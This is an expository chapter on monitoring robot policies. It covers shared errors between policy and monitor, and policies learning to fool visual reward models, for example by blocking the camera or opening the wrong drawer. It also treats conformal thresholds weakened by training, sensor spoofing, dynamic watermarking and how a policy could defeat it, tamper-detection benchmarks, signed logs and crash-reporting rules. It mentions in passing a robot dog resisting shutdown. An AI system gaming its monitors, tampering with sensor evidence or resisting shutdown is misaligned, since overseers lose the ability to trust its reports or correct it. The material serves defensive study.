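Daniels and colleagues warn that test inputs can make a machine follow its target less accurately or break its safety limits. Their controller used its largest commands just after each fault began. Later it followed the target better than the alternatives because it had learned how the fault changed the system. It restricts the test inputs to keep the system within its safety limits, but this guarantee covers only faults within the assumed ranges. If the data indicate a fault outside those ranges, Daniels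 and colleagues recommend shutting the system down immediately.

The office robot could avoid squeezing parcels by testing its gripper on a solid block between deliveries. This would miss faults that appear only during a delivery, such as a motor that weakens as it heats up. Secret test signals can also help check whether someone has tampered with a sensor, as a later section explains.

### When the policy and the monitor make the same mistake

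A second check is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the first. A monitor that shares a camera or a perception model (the network that identifies objects in the images) with the policy can repeat the policy's mistakes, as can the visual judges described earlier. If both mistake a person carrying a large box for a box, the robot drives towards the person and the monitor approves the movement.

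Suppose the policy and the monitor each miss 10% of hazards. If their mistakes are independent, they both miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of hazards. Now suppose that a shared error hides a proportion s of all hazards from both, and that each also misses a proportion r of the remaining hazards independently. Together they miss

s + (1 − s) × r²

If s is 2%, r must be about 8.2% for each to miss 10% overall. The proportion that both miss is then about 2.7%. The results for 1,000 hazards are as follows:

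| Hazards hidden by a shared error | Missed by both | Missed by the policy but caught by the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 90 |
| 20 | 27 | 73 |
| 50 | 53 | 47 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 |

A shared error that affects only 2% of hazards therefore makes a joint miss nearly three times as likely. It also limits how much other improvements can help, because both would still miss those 20 hazards even if the monitor caught every other one.

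Developers can look for shared errors by testing the policy and the monitor on the same hazards. If each misses 100 out of 1,000, both should miss about 10 of the same hazards if their errors are independent, so 40 joint misses would suggest a common cause. A second camera would solve the problem of a dirty lens, but both cameras could fail in the dark, where a lidar would still work. The test also needs a separate record of the hazards present, because counting only those visible in the shared camera's images would leave out people the camera never captured.

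## When training rewards favourable sensor readings

A policy can also learn to produce favourable sensor readings. This requires that the robot's actions affect its readings, that the readings determine a score, and that training changes the policy to raise that score. Almost every robot meets the first condition, and the other two hold whenever a developer uses a monitor's output to train a policy.

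Suppose the office robot's camera films each delivery, and a visual judge passes the delivery if the parcel seems to be on the shelf. The robot has two ways of finishing:

| Way of finishing | Deliveries that succeed | Deliveries the judge passes |
|---|---|---|
| Moves its arm away from the shelf | 70% | 70% |
| Leaves its arm in front of the camera | 40% | 90% |

The judge often misclassifies a blocked view as a finished job. If the robot blocks the view in only 10 of 1,000 deliveries, the judge passes 702 and 697 succeed, so the error has little effect. It would stay small if the monitor only raised alarms, because its output would not change the robot's behaviour. Training on the judge's verdicts would make blocked views more common, because they receive an average score of 0.9, compared with 0.7 for a clear view. If the robot ends up blocking the view every time, the judge passes 900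 deliveries and only 400 succeed.

Developers can also use a score to choose between finished policies. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 ways to score robot behaviour, treats this as less risky than training. When nobody produced the candidates with the score in mind, the score's errors tend to average out. Training works like a search for behaviour that scores well, so one rare error in the score can be enough to make it useless. But selection also becomes a search if a company keeps the policy with the fewest alarms, makes 50 variants of it and chooses again.

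### Tomatoes, corrupted rewards and a robot hand

One of the simple test environments in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike et al., 2017) illustrates the problem. An agent moves around a grid and earns a reward for every tomato that looks watered. It can also put a bucket on its head, which makes all the tomatoes look watered while they actually dry out. The researchers put the bucket there on purpose, so the example shows the incentive but not how often a robot would find such a trick by itself.

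In the same year, Everitt and colleagues gave the problem a mathematical form in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. They separated the true reward from the one the agent observes:

observed reward = C(state, true reward)

The corruption function C returns the true reward in most states, but when the bucket is on, it returns the maximum reward whatever the condition of the tomatoes. An agent cannot discover this corruption from its rewards alone, because it would receive the same images and rewards whether the bucket watered every tomato or only hid them. Everitt and colleagues showed that no learning method can guarantee good results without further assumptions about the corruption.

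A real experiment produced a similar, unplanned trick. Christiano and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots by showing people pairs of short video clips and asking which came closer to the goal. One task was to grasp an object with a robot hand. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising results from machine learning, recounts that people saw the scene from a single viewpoint, and the policy learned to place the hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers fixed the problem by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

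The hand's behaviour is an example of sensor tampering, which is sensor influence that makes the readings or their record misstate what happened, to the system's apparent advantage. The definition does not require intent. The hand blocked the camera's view just as an arm might by accident, but training rewarded the policy for doing it.

### Opening the wrong drawer

Many developers now replace the human evaluator with a visual reward model, a network that scores video of a robot against a written instruction. They usually trust such a model if it scores successes higher than failures and the robot's success rate rises during training. *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) showed that a reward model can pass both checks while the policy learns to handle the wrong object.

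In their main test, a simulated arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. A wrong-drawer failure meant that the arm did not do this but pulled the upper drawer, which was already partly open, more than 20 mm further. Before the extra training, the policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. Luo and colleagues then trained copies of it on different scores and tested each copy on the same 512 starting conditions. The average changes, in percentage points, were as follows:

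| Score used for training | Success | Wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True task completion, from the simulator | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Robometer, the reward model that served as a comparison for RoboMonitor, estimates the probability of success from eight images of an attempt. All five training runs with it raised both the success rate and the rate of wrong-drawer failures. A developer who followed only the success rate would have seen it climb from about 17% to 27% and would probably have been pleased. The runs that used true task completion as the reward show that the extra wrong-drawer failures came from the reward model rather than from practice itself.

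Luo and colleagues also ran the policies on a physical Franka arm, with 120 trials for each kind of training. The original policy opened the wrong drawer 10 times, the policies trained with Robometer 29 times, and those trained on true completion 12 times. The gap between the two kinds of training was 14.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25, so its size is uncertain. All the training took place in simulation, so the test shows that the behaviour carries over to a real arm, but not that training a real arm using its own camera would produce it.

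### Why both numbers rose

Robometer's overall accuracy hid the problem. On the original policy's attempts, it separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.85. Between successes and wrong-drawer failures, the AUROC was only 0.54, close to chance. Wrong-drawer failures made up about 17% of all failures, and Robometer recognized the rest easily, so the overall figure was

0.17 × 0.54 + 0.83 × 0.91 ≈ 0.85

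Most of the other failures made little progress and scored low, but an arm that opened the wrong drawer appeared to be doing the task. When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle one. Its score depended on the kind of task but not on which drawer the instruction named.

A formula shows what training does with such scores. Many training methods maximize the average score minus a penalty for moving away from the original policy. If β is the strength of the penalty, the best policy by this measure gives each outcome a share proportional to

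old share × average of e^(score / β)

For example, suppose that β is 0.5 and that every attempt gets the average score for its outcome:

| Outcome | Share before training | Average score | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17% | 0.64 | 30% |
| Wrong drawer | 14% | 0.61 | 23% |
| Other failure | 69% | 0.18 | 47% |

Wrong-drawer failures become more common even though they score slightly lower than successes. With light training, an outcome becomes more common if its average score is above the average for all attempts, which was 0.32. This rule is only approximate for the drawer policies, because training can also create behaviour that the original policy never showed.

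Heavier training can have a different result because the highest-scoring outcomes then matter most. In another set-up, the policy generated its movements from random noise, and training could only choose among 24 fixed noise patterns. One training method came to choose mostly the patterns that Robometer scored highest. Wrong-drawer failures became dominant, and the success rate fell in both runs. This kind of exploitation is easier to notice because the robot visibly gets worse at its job.

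### Predicting the problem before training

Because the formula uses only the original policy's attempts, a developer can check a reward model before training starts. The developer runs the original policy, labels each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and calculates the average score for each category. If wrong-object failures score higher than the attempts they could replace, training will probably make them more common.

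Luo and colleagues tested this on a second task, in which the arm had to put a red cube on a wooden block and ignore a decoy cube. The original policy chose a cube mainly by its position, so a wrong stack took the place of a correct one, and the researchers compared those two outcomes. Robometer gave higher scores to cubes taken from one of the two positions. When a similar-looking decoy was in that position, wrong stacks scored 0.67 on average and correct ones 0.55, so the researchers predicted that training would increase wrong stacks. The rate rose from 20% to 69%. In two other arrangements, they predicted no increase, and the rate fell from 18% to zero.

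The prediction was right in all nine of their studies, and they made seven of the nine predictions before training. The check took 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. It works only if someone names the bad outcome in advance and the original policy sometimes produces it. If a policy has never held its hand in front of the camera, the check can't show that the judge would reward it for doing so.

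Luo and colleagues also corrected the score in simulation. After each attempt, the software put every object that the instruction did not name back where it had started, then produced new images for Robometer to score. If the arm had opened only the upper drawer, the new images made it look as if the arm had done nothing. With this change, success on the drawer task rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9, about the same as when training rewarded true completion. Producing new images without moving the objects back did not help. A physical robot cannot undo part of a scene in this way before the camera records it.

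### Visual judges that policies exploited

General-purpose vision-language models have been even easier to exploit. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) used the model Qwen3-VL to judge whether a simulated robot had completed its task. On a nut-assembly task, the reward from Qwen3-VL rose during training, but the policy never completed the task. The model often reported success too early, for example when the robot had only picked up the object.

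Their remedy was to rewrite the judge's instruction before training. A second model proposed new wordings, and the software kept a wording if it raised

share of unfinished clips rejected + 0.01 × share of finished clips accepted

Finished clips get a small weight because a false success teaches the policy the wrong behaviour, while a missed success mostly slows learning. On a can-moving task, the judge given the original instruction accepted every finished clip but also 26.1% of the unfinished ones, for a total of 0.749. With the best new wording, it rejected every unfinished clip and accepted 68.8% of the finished ones, for a total of 1.007. Some of the new instructions described the scene incorrectly but worked better because they matched the judge's own errors, such as classifying a blue stick as red.

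The new instructions also helped when a physical arm had to put a lid on a pot. After about 100 attempts, the policy's success rate was about 20% higher than with the original wording and similar to the rate with a hand-made success test. But the clips for the can task came from three demonstrations that all ended in success, so the false-success rate of zero on those clips may not hold for the more unusual positions that a policy might reach during training.

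*SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tests judges more severely by using their scores as the only guide for training robots. The robots began with random movements and trained on 40 tasks. When GPT-5 or Google's Gemini models were the judge, the policies that failed typically scored high but almost never completed the task. Policies trained with GPT-5 reached at least 50% success on only 7 tasks, compared with 24 for those trained with the paper's own judge, also called SOLE-R1.

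Schroeder and colleagues also examined 100 attempts by hand. They attributed 42% of the failures with GPT-5, and 38% of those with Gemini-3-Pro, to the judge reporting a success that the images contradicted. For example, the judge might mistake a hidden object for a lifted one, or a gripper near an object for a grasp. They report that policies learned to put the camera or the objects in positions that produced such mistakes. The robots had a wrist camera and an external camera, so moving the arm also changed part of what the judge could see.

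This is the closest recent parallel to the grasping hand, but it is weaker evidence than the drawer experiment. The researchers were comparing rival judges with their own and did not count how often a policy gained its score by hiding something. A test with and without the wrist camera would have helped to distinguish errors in judgement from errors caused by poor camera views.

SOLE-R1 was harder to fool partly because its training included simulated attempts that went wrong. Policies exploited it more often when those attempts were left out. When SOLE-R1 failed, it usually scored attempts too low, because it missed brief contacts or gave no credit when an object was not clearly visible. The policy then had little to learn from. Schroeder and colleagues warn that policies can still exploit its errors in unfamiliar conditions, so a physical robot needs separate safeguards.

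### Why a calibrated threshold stops holding

The same pressure affects failure detectors with a conformal threshold, which limits the false-alarm rate if new runs resemble the calibration runs. Wan and colleagues point out that this guarantee can hold for a frozen policy but weakens once a developer trains the policy against the detector. Any update to the policy can make new runs differ from the calibration runs, but training against the detector also moves them towards cases the detector gets wrong.

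Suppose the office robot fails in 100 of 1,000 deliveries, and its detector catches 80 of the failures. The developer now trains the policy with a penalty for every alarm. Of the 80 failures that used to cause an alarm, suppose that 20 stay as they are, 30 turn into successes and 30 turn into failures without an alarm:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Failures with an alarm | 80 | 20 |
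| Failures without an alarm | 20 | 50 |
| Share of failures caught | 80% | 29% |

The robot fails less often, as the drawer policies did, but silent failures have more than doubled. The false-alarm rate might stay within its limit, because the penalty also discourages alarms during successful deliveries, so an operator who checked only that rate could miss the problem. If the designer had instead calibrated the threshold on failed runs to guarantee that at most 20% would go unnoticed, that guarantee would no longer hold after training.

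Calibrating again after training repairs the threshold only until the next round. Some methods recalibrate continuously, but Wan and colleagues note that their guarantee covers the long run and not any fixed number of deliveries. They suggest measuring how much of an improvement is real by scoring the first and last versions of a policy with judges that played no part in its training:

share confirmed = gain according to the other judges / gain according to the training judge

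If the training judge's average score rises from 0.3 to 0.7 and the other judges' average rises from 0.3 to 0.4, the other judges' gain is a quarter of the training judge's. But if all the judges receive the same blocked camera view, they may all give high scores to a grasp that never happened.

The survey's argument about conformal detectors is theoretical. Its literature search, which ended in early July 2026, found no robotics work that deliberately searched for a learned judge's errors in this way. The drawer experiment has since measured the effect of training on visual reward models, but it did not test a failure detector with a conformal threshold. We therefore do not know how quickly a monitor such as SAFE would lose its value under training.

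### Scoring errors, altered readings and deception

The evidence that policies exploit scoring errors is good. Luo and colleagues repeated their training runs, compared them with runs on the true outcome, and found the same effect with two reward models and on a physical arm. In the wrong-drawer case, however, the camera correctly showed which drawer had opened, so this was not sensor tampering and better sensors would not have helped. Robometer misjudged the images, and a judge that could tell the drawers apart would have avoided the error.

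There is much less evidence that policies learn to alter what their sensors show. The grasping hand did this in a simulator, and the account of the policies that exploited GPT-5 and Gemini is based on a review of selected attempts. Dharna and colleagues chose their 26 stories for being surprising, so the collection can't be used to estimate how common such behaviour is. None of these works documents a deployed robot that learned to tamper with its sensors.

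Deliberate deception would require a system to represent the monitor in some way and choose an action because it will mislead the monitor. None of the cases above needs that explanation. The hand stayed in front of the camera because people had approved of clips in which it was there, and the policy did not need a model of those people. Moving the camera would be a partial test. A policy with a fixed habit would put the hand in the old place, while one that blocked the new view would be harder to explain as a habit. Palisade Research's 2026 demonstration, in which a robot dog controlled by a language model sometimes resisted shutdown, was a small staged test and did not show a robot falsifying sensor data to deceive a monitor.

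A sceptic can reasonably describe all of this as ordinary engineering error. Developers chose a poor measure of success, training exposed it, and they corrected it with depth cues, a clearer instruction or new images. The robot that sometimes opened the wrong drawer had still become better at opening the right one. Calling such behaviour "tampering" may imply a motive when the only problem is a badly chosen score. Many of the failure detectors described earlier also watch policies that do not learn from their alarms, so training does not teach those policies to avoid triggering them.

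This reading fits the evidence about motives, but a robot that blocks its camera out of habit obstructs the monitor just as much as one that does so on purpose. The corrections also came only after somebody noticed the problem, and in the drawer experiment the usual checks would not have revealed it. Luo and colleagues report that developers increasingly use visual scores to train robots. A company can also create the incentive unintentionally. If it retrains its robots every month on the deliveries that raised no alarm, the monitor's output already influences how the policy is trained, and every failure the monitor missed enters the training data as a success.

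## Evidence the monitored system cannot alter

If the office robot can block the camera that films its deliveries, the monitor needs evidence from an independent sensor, one whose readings and records the monitored system cannot change. Judging the images better will not solve the problem. A scale built into the shelf nearly meets this standard, but the robot could press on the shelf with its arm, so the monitor should read the scale after the robot has left.

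### Redundant sensors

Suppose two lidars on the robot, each accurate to a few centimetres, place it at 10.0 m and 10.5 m along a corridor. At least one reading must be wrong, but the monitor cannot determine which. If a third lidar also gives 10.0 m, and at most one of the three is wrong, the 10.5 m reading must be wrong.

In *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012) assume that an attacker can add any error to the readings of a fixed set of q sensors, and that the other sensors are exact. They show that the monitor can then recover the machine's true state only if any two different states would produce different readings in more than 2q sensors.

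To see why, suppose two states differ in the readings of only 2q sensors. If the machine is in the first state, the attacker can falsify q of those readings to match the second state. If it is in the second state, the attacker can falsify the other q to match the first. The monitor receives the same data in both cases, so no software could tell the two states apart.

Engineers call a system observable if its sensor readings over time determine its state. In *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* (2013), Shoukry and Tabuada show that recovering the state when up to q sensors are attacked requires the system to stay observable after any 2q sensors are removed. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) states that this condition is necessary and sufficient when the sensors have no noise.

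With one corrupted sensor, q is 1, so the test is to remove any two sensors. Removing two position sensors from a robot that has two leaves nothing to locate it with. Removing two from a robot that has three leaves one, which is enough. Detecting an error takes fewer sensors than correcting it, because a single honest sensor that disagrees with the others is enough to reveal a problem:

| Corrupted position sensors | Sensors needed to detect the error | Sensors needed to correct it |
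|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 |

Sensors that measure different things do not all count towards these totals. A robot with one lidar and two wheel encoders has three sensors, but the encoders measure only movement. If the lidar has placed the robot half a metre too far along the corridor since start-up, the readings from both encoders will still be consistent with the lidar's.

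The calculation also becomes difficult with many sensors. Thirty sensors have about a billion possible combinations of corrupted and uncorrupted, and Fawzi and colleagues note that no fast general method is known for finding the smallest corrupted set that explains the data. They propose a faster method that minimizes the total size of the disagreements instead of the number of sensors that disagree, but in some systems it can correct fewer errors.

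For several sensors that measure the same position, the faster method gives the median, which also works well with noisy readings. If two uncompromised lidars give 9.9 m and 10.1 m, the median of three readings stays between those values whatever the third reading is. A false third reading of 13 m would move the average to 11 m.

All these results depend on how many sensors are corrupted, and a single cause can corrupt several at once. Three identical lidars facing the same glass door may all measure the distance to the wall behind it, so their vote would be unanimous but wrong. Three different sensors can also be corrupted together if their data pass through one computer that the policy can write to. In the Space Shuttle countdown described earlier, a single faulty relay unit made healthy computers vote one another out.

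The voting software can fail too. In the Airbus upset of 2008, false spikes from one of three units still affected the flight controls.

Using different kinds of sensor makes it less likely that a single cause will corrupt all their readings. *Attack-Aware Multi-Sensor Integration Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation Systems* (Lee, Cho and Min, 2017) combines satellite positioning with an inertial system, which calculates position from acceleration and rotation. False satellite signals do not affect the accelerometers. In a simulation, the researchers shifted a car's satellite position by 10 m after 40 seconds, and a cumulative test on the residuals raised an alarm almost immediately.

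They assumed that an attacker would corrupt only one sensor at a time, and they tested a sudden jump. A gradual shift would be harder to detect because inertial errors grow quickly. If nothing corrects an accelerometer that reads 0.01 m/s² too high, the position error after a minute is

½ × 0.01 × 60² = 18 m

A false satellite position that drifted by 10 m over the same minute could therefore pass for an ordinary inertial error.

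### Sensors outside the machine

A camera on the corridor ceiling can measure the office robot's position without the robot's sensors. A fixed laser scanner near the floor can detect feet in the strip of floor that the robot's body hides from the robot's camera.

These sensors need the same coordinates and the same clock as the robot. At 2 m/s, a clock error of 0.1 seconds looks like a position error of 20 cm. The sensors cover only the places where they are installed, so the robot could still make an unseen mistake in a storeroom without sensors. They are independent only if the robot's software cannot log in to the computer that stores their recordings. The operator should also keep their results out of training, like the verdicts of the withheld judges in the previous section.

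A disagreement between a vehicle and an outside sensor does not show which of them is wrong. In *Anomaly Detection from Cyber Threats via Infrastructure to Automated Vehicle* (2021), van der Ploeg, Smit and colleagues simulated a road junction where a car used its own sensors to check a hacked roadside camera unit that sent it false data about a pedestrian or cyclist. A Kalman filter combined the roadside data with data from the car's radar, lidar and camera, and the car ignored any measurement whose average squared residual over about 30 readings was too high.

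They ran 50 tests with errors of different sizes and durations, then repeated them without the radar and lidar:

| Car's own sensors | Roadside errors detected | Tests with a false alarm about a healthy sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Radar, lidar and camera | 72% | 6% |
| Camera only | 68% | 22% |

The missed errors were too small or too brief. At the threshold used for position, a constant error had to exceed roughly 0.4 m to be detected, and one lasting a single reading had to exceed about 2.3 m.

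The false alarms arose because the filter briefly used the false data before rejecting them. This pulled its estimate away from the truth, so correct readings from the car's sensors seemed wrong. The effect was stronger when only one other sensor contributed to the estimate. Van der Ploeg and colleagues suggest that the same method could use roadside data to check a car's own sensors, but did not test this.

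Acting on outside data can also be dangerous. *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (2026) describes simulated attacks on the messages road users send one another. In one simulation, a vehicle received a false speed report from a stationary sender, accelerated from 0.57 m/s and hit the sender at 6.57 m/s (24 km/h). A monitor can reduce this risk by using outside data only to slow or stop the machine, and never to approve a movement its own sensors would rule out. A false report could still cause a needless stop, which van der Ploeg and colleagues warn can endanger the traffic behind.

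Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known case of outside instruments exposing a machine's misleading behaviour. Their engine software detected when the car was undergoing a laboratory emissions test, for example from the position of the steering wheel, and ran the emission controls fully only during one. The cars passed the official tests, and their on-board diagnostics reported no fault.

In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University connected portable instruments to the exhaust pipes of three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. The third car, from another manufacturer, generally met it. The measurements did not explain the difference, and only in September 2015 did Volkswagen admit to US regulators that its software made the cars behave differently during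 inspections. An independent instrument used during ordinary work could also expose a learned policy that passed inspections by behaving differently during them. However, the Volkswagen case is not evidence about learned policies, because people wrote its software deliberately.

### A secret signal in the motor commands

Outside sensors are not always available, and an attacker who controls a machine's sensor data can make the machine seem healthy. The Stuxnet worm did this at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. *Dynamic Watermarking* (Satchidanandan and Kumar, 2016) reports that the worm recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor values before each attack and replayed them in a loop while it damaged the centrifuges.

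A more capable attacker can simulate the machine. If they know the control program and the false readings sent so far, they can calculate the next command, work out how a healthy machine would respond, and report that response with realistic noise added, so that the residuals look normal.

Dynamic watermarking prevents this by adding a small random signal to each motor command:

command to the motor = policy's command + secret signal

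This form of active fault diagnosis uses a test signal that is available to the monitor but kept secret from the source of the sensor data. The real machine responds to the signal, so genuine readings contain traces of it.

For example, suppose the device that drives the office robot's wheels adds or subtracts 5 cm/s at random, ten times a second. The robot responds at once, and uneven flooring adds random variation with a standard deviation of 10 cm/s. The monitor calculates two residuals:

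r₁ = reported speed − policy's command

r₂ = reported speed − policy's command − secret signal

With honest readings, r₁ contains both the secret signal and the variation from the floor, so its variance (the average squared size, in this case) is 5² + 10² = 125. The second residual contains only the variation from the floor, so its variance is 100. An attacker who does not know the signal can choose how much noise to put in the false readings, but cannot get both values right:

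| Reported speeds | Variance of r₁ | Variance of r₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 125 | 100 |
| Invented to give the right r₁ | 125 | 150 |
| Invented to give the right r₂ | 75 | 100 |

The variance of r₂ is too high in the second row because subtracting a signal that the readings do not contain adds 25 to the variance.

Satchidanandan and Kumar propose these two variance tests and prove that a dishonest sensor can pass both indefinitely only if the average squared size of its distortion is zero. This holds even if the sensor knows the machine's true state, as long as it cannot separate the secret signal from the natural variation.

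A monitor can also measure the correlation directly by multiplying each r₁ by the secret signal and averaging the results. In the example, genuine readings give an average of 25 and invented ones give zero. After 100 readings, which take 10 seconds to collect, random variation in this average is about 5, so a threshold of 12.5 gives the wrong answer about 1% of the time. Doubling the signal would reduce the number of readings needed by more than half, but the robot's speed would also fluctuate twice as much.

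### Watermarking on real vehicles

Porter, Joshi and colleagues (2018), in *Simulation and Real-World Evaluation of Attack Detection Schemes*, tested the method on a Segway robot that drove down a 16-metre hallway at 0.6 m/s. In one attack, they added random errors to the sensor readings. In the other, they replaced the readings with simulated ones whose residuals had the same distribution as in normal operation.

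They compared watermarking with three tests that use only residuals, and set every threshold to give false alarms on 1% of time steps. The table shows the share of time steps during the attacks on which each test raised an alarm. Where an entry is a range, it covers three settings of the same test.

| Test | Random errors | Simulated readings |
|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | 47% | 0% |
| CUSUM | 51–58% | 0% |
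| Moving average of residuals | 32–39% | 0% |
| Dynamic watermarking | 100% | 95–100% |

The ordinary tests failed to detect simulated readings. With thresholds set for a 5% false-alarm rate, the chi-squared test raised an alarm on only 3% of time steps during the attack, so the robot seemed healthier than usual. Porter and colleagues suggest that this happened because the simulated residuals followed a bell curve more closely than the real ones did.

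The secret signal raised the robot's average position error from 2.6 cm to 5.1 cm. This increase hardly matters in a hallway but could matter for a robot that places parcels on a narrow shelf. The 1% false-alarm rate also meant about one false alarm every five seconds.

The method has since worked on a vehicle that turned and changed speed. In *Detecting Deception Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles via Linear Time-Varying Dynamic Watermarking*, Porter, Dey and colleagues (2020) drove a one-tenth-scale rover around a 38.8-metre track and began replaying old readings after 15 seconds. They repeated the attack 20 times and reported quick, repeatable detection with a threshold set for a 0.2% false-alarm rate. They first drove the same track 100 times to calibrate the monitor, which would be hard for an office robot that takes a different route every hour.

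Watermarking also needs a good model of the machine. *Dynamic Watermarking for General LTI Systems* (2017) shows that a persistent disturbance such as wind can invalidate the test unless the model includes it. For the office robot, a long ramp might have the same effect.

### Keeping the signal from the policy

In these experiments, the attacker was separate from the program that controlled the vehicle. If the policy itself might falsify readings, the secret signal has to be added after the policy issues its command. A policy that generated the signal or received it as an input could include the expected traces in false readings.

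The policy must also be unable to learn the signal any other way. If it can read the final motor command, it can subtract its own command and recover the signal exactly. An accurate reading of the motor current could reveal almost as much. The random number generator, the device that adds the signal and the software that runs the test therefore need to be outside the policy's control, and the policy should not receive precise motor data before the monitor does. Restricting this data could make the robot harder to control, because many policies use it.

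Even then, watermarking checks only readings that respond to the motors. A signal in the wheel commands can show that the speed readings are real, but not that a parcel is on the right shelf. Watermarking would not have exposed the simulated hand placed between the camera and the object, because the camera images were genuine. It is also poor at detecting short deceptions. The proof concerns an average over unlimited time, and a policy that falsified readings for 0.2 seconds to hide a collision would alter only two of the 100 readings in the example.

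### Learning to recognize tampering

Another approach is to train a classifier to recognize when good measurements do not reflect a good outcome. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) provides four datasets for testing this approach. The work is based on the idea that a model that accurately predicts measurements, including misleading ones, may contain information about how they were produced.

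One set consists of short computer programs that control a virtual vault containing a diamond. A "robber" and a "protector" each change the vault, and three measurements then check the diamond's shine, hardness and printed description. The robber might replace the diamond with an equally hard rock, while other code makes the vault report the right shine and description. All three measurements would then indicate that the diamond is present even though it is gone.

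The training data have two parts. In the trusted part, the programs are simple enough that the measurements always match the truth. In the untrusted part, the measurements may not match the truth, and the classifier receives no true labels. The diamond set has 5,000 trusted programs and 20,000 untrusted ones. In 40% of the untrusted programs, all the measurements are good and the diamond is there; these are real positives. In another 10%, all the measurements are good but the diamond is gone; these are fake positives.

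Anyone who believed the measurements would be wrong about one in five of the programs that passed all three checks. The benchmark uses AUROC to measure how well a classifier scores real positives above fake ones. The measurements alone give an AUROC of 0.5, because they are identical in both groups. Ordinary training can easily fail too. In the trusted data, "the diamond is there" and "all the measurements are good" are always true together, so a classifier may learn to detect good measurements instead of the diamond.

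Roger and colleagues' methods did better than simple ones on most of the four datasets, but did not match a classifier trained on the true labels. The researchers also built the discrepancies into the data by hand instead of training a system to tamper with measurements.

All the data were text, such as program code and stories written by GPT-4, so the results do not show that the approach works on robot sensors. For the office robot, the trusted data could be deliveries that a person had watched, and the untrusted data could be all the others. But the watched deliveries would have to be free of tampering, and the approach would need a model that predicts the robot's readings well, including in cases of tampering. Camera images and torque readings are also much noisier than the output of a short program.

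### Signed readings and write-once logs

A camera can digitally sign its images so that later changes are detectable. The signature is a code that the camera calculates from each image with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check whether the signature still matches the image, and changing even a single pixel makes the check fail.

A log can also link each entry to the one before:

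code of this entry = H(reading, time, code of the previous entry)

A hash function turns data of any length into a short code and makes it practically impossible to find different data with the same code. When each log entry's code is computed from both the entry and the previous code, changing entry 500 changes its code and all later codes. Write-once storage adds further protection because it prevents anyone from overwriting or deleting old entries.

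The chain alone does not stop an attacker who controls the whole computer, because they can change an entry and recalculate every later code. The robot should regularly send the latest code to a computer that it cannot alter. If it does this once a minute, an attacker could still rewrite up to the last minute of data before a crash, which may be the most important part. The outside computer should also raise an alarm if a minute passes without a new code, because the recording may be missing.

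The secret key that signs the images has to be stored in the sensor or in a protected chip, where the policy can't reach it. If the policy's computer signs the images after processing them, it can put a valid signature on a false image. An attacker might also present an old signed image as a new one. The monitor can prevent this by sending the camera a fresh random number to include in each signature.

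Signing camera data adds little work for a modern computer, but the operator has to store the data, protect the keys and replace any key that leaks. The operator can then show that nobody changed the data after the camera signed them. The signature does not show that the camera had a clear view, since the camera will also sign images taken while the robot's arm blocks the lens.

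## Crash recorders and legal reporting duties

A signed log helps a regulator only if the machine recorded the event and its operator hands the log over. If a robotaxi lightly hits a cyclist, its software doesn't detect the contact, and nobody complains, the company has nothing to report. Even when a company knows what happened, it can leave details out because it writes the report itself. Cruise, for example, did not disclose in its first two reports on the 2023 crash that its robotaxi had dragged the pedestrian.

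### The US order on crash reports

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required crash reports from named companies since 2021. The current rules are in NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on 16 June 2025 and runs until April 2028. The order covers automated driving systems, which perform the whole driving task, and Level 2 systems, which steer and control speed while the driver keeps watching the road. A company must report a crash on a public road if the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end, and if the crash had one of these results:

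| Result of the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 system |
|---|---|---|
| A death, hospital treatment, an airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user struck | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
| A vehicle towed away | Within 5 days | No report |
| Property damage above $1,000 | By the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Less damage, but the car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | By the 15th of the next month | No report |

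The deadline runs from the day the company receives notice of the crash. Notice includes information from any source, such as vehicle data, a customer complaint, a lawsuit or a news story. The company must report even if it has not verified the facts. A late or untruthful report can cost the company up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

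The broad definition of notice stops a company from ignoring a crash just because its own software missed it. However, the order does not require a car to detect or transmit anything. A company whose cars send little data will therefore learn of and report fewer crashes without breaking the rules.

### What the machine itself must record

UN Regulation 157 covers cars that can keep their lane and speed without the driver's constant attention, in countries that apply the regulation (the US does not). Each car must have a data storage system that records certain events, including the driver switching automated driving on or off, a request for the driver to take over, an emergency manoeuvre, a serious failure and a detected collision.

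Each log entry gives the type of event, the reason for it where relevant, and the date and time. These entries can show whether the system or the driver was in control, but not why the car failed to brake. A collision that the software fails to detect leaves no collision entry. A separate event data recorder stores quantities such as speed around the time of a crash. The data stay in the car, in a form that investigators can read through a standard interface, and the manufacturer must protect them against manipulation. National law determines who may access the data.

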